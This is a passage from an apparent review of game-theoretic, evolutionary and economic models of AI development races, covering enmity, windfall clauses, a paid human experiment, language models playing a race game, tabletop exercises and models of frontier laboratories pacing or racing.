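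An enmity of 0.5 is extraordinary, because it means a team would accept a 50% chance of catastrophe to keep a competitor from succeeding. An enmity of 0.1 seems much more plausible for a company, although a government that expects a hostile power to dominate it might well have a higher one. In the two-team rows of the table, raising enmity from 0.1 to 1 changes the risk under public information by a factor of about seven.

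The name "enmity" is also slightly misleading, because $e$ depends on more than hostility. In the example of Alpha and Beta, winning was worth 10 and losing 2. If a disaster is worth 0, enmity is 0.8. If the developers come to see a disaster as worth −30, enmity falls to 0.2 without any change in how they feel about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that the stakes of the technology matter too. States building a next-generation fighter jet have little reason to cut corners on safety, even against a bitter rival, because coming second does them little harm. They also presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

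Reducing enmity doesn't eliminate the risk when capabilities are private. With two teams and $\mu = 1$, the risk falls only towards one-third as enmity approaches zero. Even when teams hardly care who wins, caution can be self-defeating, because a team that took more care would fall behind and let a less careful team win.

### What the model predicts

Armstrong and colleagues draw directional predictions from the formulas, and note exceptions to some of them.

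| Change | Predicted effect on the risk of disaster | Exceptions they note |
|---|---|---|
| More teams | Rises | Can fall under private information when skill counts for a lot |
| More enmity | Rises | None |
| Skill counts for more | Falls | None |
| Teams learn their own capability | Rises | None |
| Teams also learn their rivals' capabilities | Rises when enmity is at its maximum | Can fall when enmity is low and skill counts for little |

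Under private information, adding teams can reduce the risk because only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. This exception is small. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when $\mu$ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5 percent. The formulas also make five teams safer than two when enmity is below about 0.09, even if skill counts for little, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues don't mention.

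The last row of the table is less settled than the others because the effect of learning about rivals depends on both enmity ($e$) and $\mu$. When $e = 1$, learning about rivals makes no difference until $\mu$ passes 1. At $\mu = 2$, with two teams, it raises the risk from 0.33 to 0.42. When $e = 0.5$, it makes the race safer until $\mu$ is about 1.7. We therefore need values for both $e$ and $\mu$ to know whether laboratories should reveal their progress, and nobody has measured $\mu$ either.

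These predictions long predate the conduct of today's frontier developers, which counts in the model's favor. But they contain no dates, and they express the sizes of effects only in terms of quantities that nobody has measured. In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) recommend acting on the results only if they also hold in more realistic models.

The model also can't show that speed and safety conflict, because the score $c - s$ assumes that they do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the work among those that argue for this assumption. The model does describe how far teams will sacrifice safety once the conflict exists. If precautions also made a system work better, as some do, the score would have to be different and the race might not be dangerous.

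### One choice, equal enmity, known risk

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once, at the same time as the others. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that a laboratory may change its safety effort radically, especially if its leaders come to believe that their current work threatens human survival. The commenter saw this as a reason to doubt that learning about their own progress makes teams more dangerous. The objection is a good one, because a team in the model learns only its chance of winning from its own capability, while a real team that finds itself close to AGI also learns that the danger is near.

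Developers have other options in models that include time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that may deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a dynamic model in which a wider gap between the competitors raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In the 2013 model, a wider gap can only make the leader safer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms change speed at any time and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, which is the opposite of the claim that secrecy helps.

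The model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, which is plainly false for nations and probably for companies too. Under public information, this assumption could lead a forecaster to study the wrong team. The derivation of $s = \Delta/e$ uses only the second team's payoffs, so $e$ is the second team's enmity. A leader that wished its rival well would still have to cut corners if the rival were hostile. To predict how careful the leader will be, a forecaster should therefore find out how hostile the second team is to the leader.

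The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their systems are, since $s$ is both the precaution a team chooses and the probability that it works. Real developers disagree about the danger, sometimes widely. The model can't predict a disaster caused by a team that wrongly thinks its system is safe, even if a forecaster knows the team's enmity precisely. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement, along with unequal enmity and less precise information about capabilities.

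The model's predictions depend even on its assumption that safety comes in degrees. Roussel and colleagues replace that assumption with a choice between racing and pausing, and let a catastrophe be worse than losing the race. Two of their outcomes, both states pausing and both racing, match the 2013 model. They also get a stag hunt and the Subversion region, where only the leader pauses. The binary choice probably matters more than the change in how bad a catastrophe is, because in the 2013 model a disaster is already worse than losing whenever enmity is below 1.

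### When luck matters

The team with the highest score always wins in the 2013 model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in a race between two states. If $k$ is a state's score, its capability minus its safety level, then

$$\Pr(\text{state 1 wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1) + \exp(m k_2)}.$$

They call $m$ decisiveness. When $m = 0$, both developers are equally likely to win. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time when $m = 6$, and 99 percent when $m = 50$. As $m$ grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

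Whether public information is more dangerous than private information then depends on $m$. In an example with $\mu = 1.44$ and enmity at 0.9, it is more dangerous when $m$ is above about 6 and safer when $m$ is below that. States that know each other's capability compete less if they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they are close. If luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so under public information both states quickly become more careful as $m$ falls. Under private information they respond more slowly, because a small change in $m$ initially has little effect on their chance of winning.

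At those settings, the difference also nearly vanishes at the other extreme, where the best score always wins and the 2013 formulas give a risk of 0.495 under both private and public information. The original claim still holds in part, because at every level of $m$ states are at least as safe when they know nothing as when they know only their own capability.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of rivals' capabilities helps early in a race or in a novel field, and does harm late in a race or in a well-established field, at least when enmity is high. They expect decisiveness ($m$) to be low while researchers are still looking for an approach that works, and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. Today's frontier models mostly refine and enlarge their predecessors, so they seem to belong nearer the high end. But Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that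 $m$ is difficult to quantify, and a forecaster who puts it at 10 when it is really 5 would be wrong about whether public knowledge helps or harms.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The winner's precautions count for a share $\gamma$ of overall safety and the loser's count for the rest. With no information, no luck, $\mu = 1$ and enmity at 1, the risk is 0.50 when only the winner's precautions matter and 0.75 when both sides' count equally. Each state takes less care when precautions are shared this way because it bears fewer of the consequences of its own carelessness. This version may be more realistic for AI, since several companies run very capable systems at the same time and any of them could have an accident.

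For evidence, Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private information with a small or large gap:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

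The missile race is the most instructive example. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode fits the prediction that a state will take risks if it thinks it is behind but can't see its rival's real position.

The cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Each cell has only one case, and the researchers chose the cases knowing how they turned out. The evidence is mostly about how fast states built weapons or rockets, with little on how much safety work they did. The classification is also debatable. South Africa had a handful of bombs and feared retaliation from two superpowers, so its gap with a capable leader could easily count as large. The model would then predict high risk, but the table lists the risk as low.

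### Sharing the winner's gains

If enmity drives the danger, reducing what a team loses by coming second should make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the 2013 model to calculate the effect of one such measure, a windfall clause. Under this clause, developers promise that if one of them makes extremely large profits from AI, it will give a share $\tau$ of those profits to good causes.

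Losers benefit if they value those causes more than they value a rival's profits. Let $d$ be a firm's enmity towards the donations, measured on the same scale as $e$, so that $d = 0$ means it values the donated money as highly as its own profits. The firms then behave as if their enmity towards one another were

$$e' = e \cdot \frac{1 - \tau}{1 - \tau d}.$$

Bova and colleagues consider a race between two firms with public information, $\mu = 2$ and $e = 0.5$ to be typical. Without a windfall clause, the risk of disaster in this race is 23 percent. If the firms pledge half the windfall and $d$ is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the risk falls to 13 percent. If they pledge all of it, effective enmity and the risk both fall to zero.

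A firm gives up some of its prize by signing, but signing also makes a disaster less likely, which raises the prize's expected value. In this example each firm expects 0.58 without a clause and $1 - d$ with a full pledge, so it gains by joining as long as $d$ is below about 0.42. Firms gain more when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, $\mu = 1$ and maximal enmity, each expects 0.03 without a clause, so it would pledge the entire windfall even if it considered the donations 96 percent as bad as a disaster.

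This conclusion depends on every competitor signing the pledge, because otherwise it does not bind the winner in the version that Bova and colleagues analyse. Firms must also trust the winner to pay, but a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to ignore the courts.

Under Bova and colleagues' formulas, a firm can have an incentive to leave the clause in the middle of the race, although they argue that no firm would have one, even after learning the others' capabilities. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead in the typical race would take full precautions without a clause, so the pledge costs it money and brings it nothing in return. Two firms are that far apart in 56 percent of such races. The leader's departure would not make the race more dangerous, but the good causes would lose their money.

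The calculation predicts that developers which share the winner's gains will take more care. The size of the effect still depends on $e$ and $\mu$, and now also on how much each firm values the donations.

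## An evolutionary race game and its tests on people and language models

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, working out the best reply to all the others. But real companies often copy whoever seems to be doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race on that assumption, using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread through a population when they do better than the alternatives. One of these researchers later ran a version of the game with paid participants. Few other models of AI racing have faced a preregistered test like this, in which researchers file their hypotheses before collecting any data.

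### How the game works

Two developers race to dominate a field of AI by being the first to complete $W$ steps of work. In each round, each developer chooses Safe or Unsafe. Safe development costs $c$ and completes one step, while Unsafe development costs nothing and completes $s > 1$ steps. The developers share a market worth $b$ per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a prize $B$, which the two split equally if they tie.

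A developer that always chooses Unsafe has a probability $p_r$ of causing a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned. If it chooses Unsafe half the time, it runs half that risk. In the basic game, the disaster hurts only the developer that caused it.

Each developer follows one of three strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe or Conditionally Safe. A Conditionally Safe developer starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move, as in tit-for-tat.

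Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers. Now and then a developer with average payoff $f_A$ looks at another with payoff $f_B$ and adopts its strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}}.$$

$\beta$ is the intensity of selection. When it is zero, a developer has a 50% chance of copying another, whatever either earns. When it is large, developers almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never someone who earns less. They also occasionally pick a strategy at random, which modellers call mutation. The model estimates how common each strategy becomes in the population in the long run, so it does not describe the conduct of any one company.

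### The two thresholds

Suppose the race is short and the prize is so large that $b$ and $c$ hardly matter. Each strategy then earns the following per round, in units of $B/W$:

| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | $1/2$ | $0$ |
| Always Unsafe | $(1-p_r)\,s$ | $(1-p_r)\,s/2$ |

Two safe developers tie and get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish $s$ times sooner and keep their winnings only if they avoid disaster. Both developers are better off safe when $1/2$ is greater than $(1-p_r)s/2$, which means

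$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Which strategy spreads is a different question, because a developer meets rivals of both kinds. If the two kinds are equally common, Always Safe earns more when $1/2 + 0$ is greater than $(1-p_r)(s + s/2)$, or

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

Conditionally Safe developers face the same threshold. They fall behind an unsafe rival in the first round, and copying the rival afterwards never closes the gap. The threat of retaliation protects cooperation in many repeated games, but in a short race retaliation comes too late to protect it.

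If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, so that $s = 1.5$, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. They divide races into three regions:

| Probability of disaster | Better for both developers | What spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the middle region the dilemma zone, and they think a short race needs regulation only there. The zone grows with the number of developers. For $N$ developers, the 3 in the upper threshold becomes $N(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N)$, which raises that threshold to 0.94 for five developers, while the lower threshold stays at 0.33. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that more teams usually make a race more dangerous. In this game, more developers add danger because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe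 developer, who then wins.

The upper threshold is high even when cutting corners saves almost no time. At $s = 1.1$ it is 0.70, so developers would accept a 69 percent chance of ruin to go 10 percent faster. The threshold is this high because the faster developer always wins the whole prize, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed how much the 2013 model's results change when luck can affect who wins, and this model's results would probably change in the same way.

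"Better for both developers" also counts only the racers' own earnings. Han and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster also takes some or all of the rival's earnings, and the thresholds for short races did not change. But in this game, a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose, so we can't infer from this result what would happen if a disaster could do far more harm to the rival, or to everyone else, than the race was worth.

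When a race is so long that only yearly profits matter, not the prize, the model can predict too much caution. With $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and nobody checking for unsafe work, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each, before any disaster. Both do better safe only when $p_r$ is above 0.5, but the model favours Conditionally Safe over Always Unsafe from 0.25 upwards. Between those values, it predicts safety even though both developers would earn more by being unsafe. To use the model, a forecaster therefore has to know $s$, $p_r$ and whether developers are racing for a prize they expect soon, and nobody has measured $s$ or $p_r$ for AI.

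Two extensions change these results. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the developers on a network where each races only against its neighbours. A regular grid makes almost no difference, but unsafe development becomes much rarer when a few developers have many rivals and most have few. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, though doing so slows them too. A punishment strong enough to stop both the punisher and the rival removes the dilemma zone when the prize is large. But punishment can also hold back development in races where the risk is low and both sides would gain from speed. Rewarding careful developers avoids that problem in several of the paper's scenarios. Both papers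 use mathematics and simulation, with no data from real developers.

### Paying people to race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. They told participants to imagine running a company in a race for technological supremacy and paired each with an anonymous competitor. In every round the two chose at the same time, and then saw each other's move, earnings, progress and risk. A participant's earnings in each round were:

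| | Competitor chooses Safe | Competitor chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

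The winner could then lose all its earnings from the race in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing its earnings. The loser faced no such risk, no matter how often it had chosen Unsafe.

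The payoffs in each round follow Han and colleagues' formula, with $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$, but the race differs from theirs in that the prize is much smaller relative to the other earnings and two unsafe companies don't finish any sooner than two safe ones. Repeating the earlier comparisons with the experiment's payoffs moves the thresholds from 0.33 and 0.78 to about 0.13 and 0.66. The three treatments, with maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent, therefore fall in three different regions. Imitation should produce mostly Unsafe play in the first two treatments and mostly Safe play in the third.

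### What the participants did

Domingos and Han filed their plan in May 2024, with only two treatments, 60 and 90 percent. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90 percent. They also expected how often people chose Unsafe to be related to their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles.

Neither hypothesis held. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) reports what the evolutionary model predicts under strong selection, before it is fitted to the data. The next table compares those predictions with the share of people's choices that were Unsafe from the second round on, and adds the expected payoffs for two constant strategies.

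| Maximum risk | Payoff if both always play Safe | Payoff if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe share predicted | Unsafe share observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model predicts a very large drop in Unsafe choices between 60 and 90 percent, but people's behaviour hardly changed. At 90 percent they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. A player who chose Unsafe at the average rate and won had about an even chance of losing everything.

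This failure counts against the imitation model more than against game theory in general. Suppose each player can only be Always Safe or Always Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player whose competitor is Always Unsafe expects 6.8 from doing the same and 5.4 from playing Safe. At both 90 and 60 percent, it is an equilibrium for both players to be safe and also for both to be unsafe. Both treatments are therefore stag hunts, and this analysis alone gives no reason to expect a difference between them.

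Domingos and Han added the 10 percent treatment after seeing that people in the first two were not behaving as the original model predicted. They collected those data in November 2024 and July 2025. People did choose Unsafe more often at 10 percent, by about eight percentage points, and a simple comparison of averages makes the difference statistically significant. (One figure caption in the paper has the direction the wrong way round, but the summary statistics are clear.)

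That difference may partly reflect who took part. South Africans made up 69 percent of the analysed participants in the 10 percent treatment, 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment and 43 percent in the 90 percent treatment. In a regression that accounts for nationality, sex, age, attitude to risk and the influence of paired players on each other, the treatment's effect could be due to chance.

### Following the rival, or falling behind?

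With both hypotheses rejected, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such an exploratory analysis can suggest a hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. They used logistic regressions, in which a positive coefficient means that a factor goes with higher odds of choosing Unsafe. The results for the two factors they emphasise are:

| Regression | Rival chose Unsafe last round | Each step ahead of the rival |
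|---|---|---|
| Factors entered separately | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| The same, plus own first choice | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| Factors allowed to interact | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| The same, plus own first choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered regression | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The link with the rival's last move is the more convincing of the two. A coefficient of 0.607 would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 65 percent. It resembles a positive reaction coefficient in Richardson's equations and has the same weakness. Some pairs may have contained two people who liked taking chances. In the preregistered regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the coefficient falls by more than half and narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level.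 We would expect this if part of the apparent reaction were really a difference between pairs.

The evidence on race position is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only one of the five regressions gives a significant result, and two have the wrong sign. Even the significant coefficient of −0.296 applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Adding the interaction terms gives −0.08 if only the rival chose Unsafe, 0.17 if only the player did, and 0.21 if both did. By these estimates, a player who has just chosen Unsafe is more likely to choose it again when ahead than when behind.

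One reason may be that Unsafe moves put players ahead. Pham and colleagues report that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Someone who likes to rush will tend to be in front and keep rushing, which could hide a real fear of falling behind. The data can't separate a player's tendency to rush from the effect of falling behind, because positions weren't assigned at random. A follow-up experiment could do so by giving one player a head start.

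### How well the model fits

Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of their own game that matches the results much better. It adds a fourth strategy, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. They chose the strategies based on the regression results, so the model was bound to resemble the participants' behaviour somewhat.

They also adjusted the intensity of selection, $\beta$, and the mutation rate. The strong-selection version uses $\beta = 2$ and a mutation rate of 0.02, while the best-fitting version uses $\beta = 0.01$ and a mutation rate of 0.05. A player is practically certain to copy someone who earns 50 units more when $\beta = 2$, but has only a 62 percent chance of doing so when $\beta = 0.01$.

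Weakening selection almost guarantees a reasonable fit. If payoffs made no difference, the four strategies would be equally common, and exactly half of all choices would be Unsafe at every level of risk, because each strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped. People chose Unsafe between 56 and 64 percent of the time, which is close to what a nearly random model would predict, and there are only three treatments to match.

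The 10 percent treatment provides some support for the model. Before anyone had collected those data, an updated version predicted that a lower maximum risk would produce clearer differences, and the difference went in the predicted direction. This was an out-of-sample test of a directional prediction, but it would be more persuasive if Domingos and Han had preregistered it and drawn all three groups from similar populations.

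Some of the model's logic also depends on an unusual rule in the experiment, that only the winner can suffer a setback. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the model's only equilibrium is for both players to be Conditionally Safe. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a Conditionally Safe player stays half a step behind, never wins and so never faces a setback. But a real developer that rushes and comes second has still built a dangerous system.

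Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three levels. If an opponent always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once to take a half-step lead, then play Safe for the rest of the race. Over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this wins the whole prize instead of half, at a 10 percent risk of a setback. A player doesn't have to like risk to use this strategy, and might find it just by counting steps. An outsider would find it hard to distinguish careful developers that keep a small lead over equally careful rivals from developers that aren't racing.

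The larger problem is that no treatment had people developing alone, so the results can't show how much safety neglect the competition caused. Setbacks also affected only the person who took the risk, so participants never had to decide whether to endanger anyone else. Their competitors were anonymous, which gave them no reason to like or dislike each other, and the experiments on group hostility covered in a later section suggest that such feelings can matter. The results show that people often take a risk that affects only themselves when it helps them win £2, and that making the risk much larger may not stop them.

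### The same race with language models

Researchers could run many more races if language models behaved like human participants. In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, tested whether they do. They first repeated the human analysis and got almost exactly the published coefficients, so at least the arithmetic behind those results is sound.

Their next step was to check whether a model understands the game. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and got these results:

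| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen did very well when tested on the game's rules, but it mostly failed to work out who was ahead and what a move was likely to earn. When the researchers showed it a card setting out the consequences of each move, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the card revealed nothing about the rival's next move.

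The wording of the task also affected choices. The game produced no Unsafe choices at any level of risk when it was told as a technology race, but other stories with the same rules produced up to about 33 percent. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, a change that would not matter to a player who understood the game. Six of the stories led to different behaviour from a plain description of the game when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe.

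Pham and colleagues then ran races with seven other models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. They report no comprehension results for these models, only for Qwen. The larger models may well understand the game better, but the study doesn't establish that.

The seven models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, the rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and from 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. People averaged 56 percent. For five of the models, the researchers also report this rate over whole races at each level of risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

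| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded to the level of risk more than people did, and in the direction the theory predicts. Claude Opus 5 responded even more strongly, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. At those two levels, its choices were much closer than people's to the predictions of the evolutionary model with strong selection.

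GPT-5.4-nano's percentages in the table are nearly the same as people's, which makes it look like the best substitute for them, but it seems to choose its moves differently. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next move and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's previous move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and nothing else predicted GPT-5.4-nano's moves well either. A researcher who used GPT-5.4-nano to find out how developers respond to a rival's haste would probably conclude that they hardly respond.

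Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in that respect, with 51 percent of the weight on the rival's last move, but it chose Unsafe far less often. Its play also varied much less. When the researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's games fell into two. Variety matters for forecasting a race because one reckless competitor may be enough to set the pace for everyone else.

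Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some of the models what sort of executive they were playing, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. People's attitude to risk, measured before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played. A forecaster could therefore get nearly any answer from some of these models by changing the description of the executive, and would still not know which description fits the head of a real laboratory.

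For now, these models can't replace human players. They are useful for checking whether a game's instructions are confusing or whether a result depends on their wording. Models trained to predict human choices may do better (see the section on forecasting social outcomes). But even a perfect imitation of these participants would only tell us how people play for £2, and we would still need to know how closely they resemble the people who run AI companies.

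### Expert exercises

Tabletop exercises can involve people with much more relevant experience. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams act as governments and technology companies while facilitators decide what their moves lead to. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2025) draws lessons from these games. Players can negotiate, bluff, form alliances or try something no modeller had thought of, so the games are a good way to discover which options a model has left out. They are less useful for estimating how likely a race is, because the designers decide how much teams gain from speed and the facilitators decide when something goes wrong. If most teams race, the rules may be responsible. The participants have also usually chosen to spend a day thinking about AI risk, and none of them will lose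 a company or an election if they fall behind. An organiser could learn more by running the same scenario many times, changing only one thing, such as the number of rivals, and writing down predictions beforehand.

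## Economic models of frontier laboratories from 2025 and 2026

In the evolutionary game, companies copy whoever earns more. Economists more often assume that companies look ahead and choose whatever they expect to be most profitable, and between late 2025 and autumn 2026 several economists built models of AI development on that assumption. The five models below are all theoretical. Readers can compare their predictions and find the assumptions behind them, but can't yet check the predictions against what laboratories did.

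### Two firms and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate $g$, slower than a racing firm's capability. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per year of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

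A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate $\beta$ when its rival's does. The firms care only about these profits, not about the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about that harm.

Here is an example with made-up numbers and a constant hazard above the threshold. Let $\alpha$ be 20 percent a year and $\beta$ 10 percent, let safety advance half as fast as a racing firm, and let firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. Both firms start exactly at the threshold. If both race, each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year. With a hazard of 8 percent a year, the firm is worth

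$$\frac{1}{0.15 - 0.10 + 0.08} \approx 7.7$$

times its current yearly profit. If both pace, by advancing only as fast as safety does, profits grow by 5 percent a year without any risk, and the firm is worth $1/(0.15 - 0.05) = 10$ times its yearly profit. Pacing gives up 5 points of growth to avoid an 8 percent yearly chance of losing everything, so both firms are better off.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
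|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 8% a year | 7.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing |

The boundaries between these regions are

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\,\alpha,$$

which are 5 and 10 percent a year in the example. The lower boundary is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down. Below it, racing is worth more than pacing even if the rival would cooperate. The upper boundary is the growth a firm gives up when it slows down alone. Above it, a firm in the lead would rather slow down than keep racing, even against a rival that never slows. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same boundaries apply to an "effective" hazard, the constant one that would make racing equally valuable.

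The low-hazard result rules out permanent pacing only in equilibria where firms respond just to the current state of the race. To prove that firms race in every equilibrium, including those where they respond to each other's past conduct, Fudenberg and Koh also need to assume that firms discount the future heavily. In the example, this means a discount rate above 47 percent a year.

Under the pacing strategy, two evenly matched firms that are already above the threshold stop and wait for safety to catch up only if the wait is short enough. With a hazard of 8 percent, they accept a wait of at most about 2.3 years. If safety is further behind than that, they race on, because waiting would still expose them to the danger and they would also give up growth. A forecaster would therefore need to know how far today's systems exceed what safety research can handle, as well as the hazard and the growth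 rates.

### Two outcomes from the same facts

Between the two boundaries, the model does not determine whether the firms race or pace, even when every parameter is known exactly. Both race if each expects the other to race, and both pace if each expects the other to pace for as long as it does the same and to race forever after any breach. In the example with a hazard of 8 percent, racing carries a 55 percent chance of disaster within ten years, while pacing carries none.

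Both firms prefer pacing in this region, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone, because what a firm gains by doing so depends on how the other responds. As in the stag hunt, we can't predict whether they will pace without knowing what each expects the other to do.

The region can also be very wide. Its upper boundary is $\alpha/(\alpha-\beta)$ times its lower one, a factor of two in the example. If a rival's progress hurt a firm almost as much as its own progress helped, with $\beta$ at 18 percent, the region would run from 1 to 10 percent a year. The model therefore predicts least about the markets where companies mostly take business from each other, which are the ones people worry about. (A higher $\beta$ actually makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that advance together gain little.)

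This limits how far anyone can test the model. In the middle region, both racing and pacing are consistent with it, and laboratories could switch from one to the other with no change in profits or hazard, merely because they had revised their expectations. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper by describing how Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for companies to pace the frontier, and how the heads of other AI companies soon voiced support. Such statements might change what companies expect of each other, but the model gives no way to estimate how much talk that would take.

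The model makes a clearer prediction about secrecy. If firms see each other's progress only after a fixed lag, when a new system comes into use, a firm can race and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle region, firms therefore keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. With a hazard of 8 percent, the longest lag that permits pacing is about eight years, far longer than any company keeps a model to itself. At 5.5 percent it is about one year, and at 5.1 percent a little over two months. A lag of a few months would therefore prevent pacing only if the hazard were close to the lower boundary.

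### Three laboratories and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies a race among three laboratories in months and percentages. The race covers the takeoff period, from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts a constant share of its compute into improving capabilities and another 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and lowers the danger at every later stage, so a slower laboratory reaches each stage better prepared but also spends longer there.

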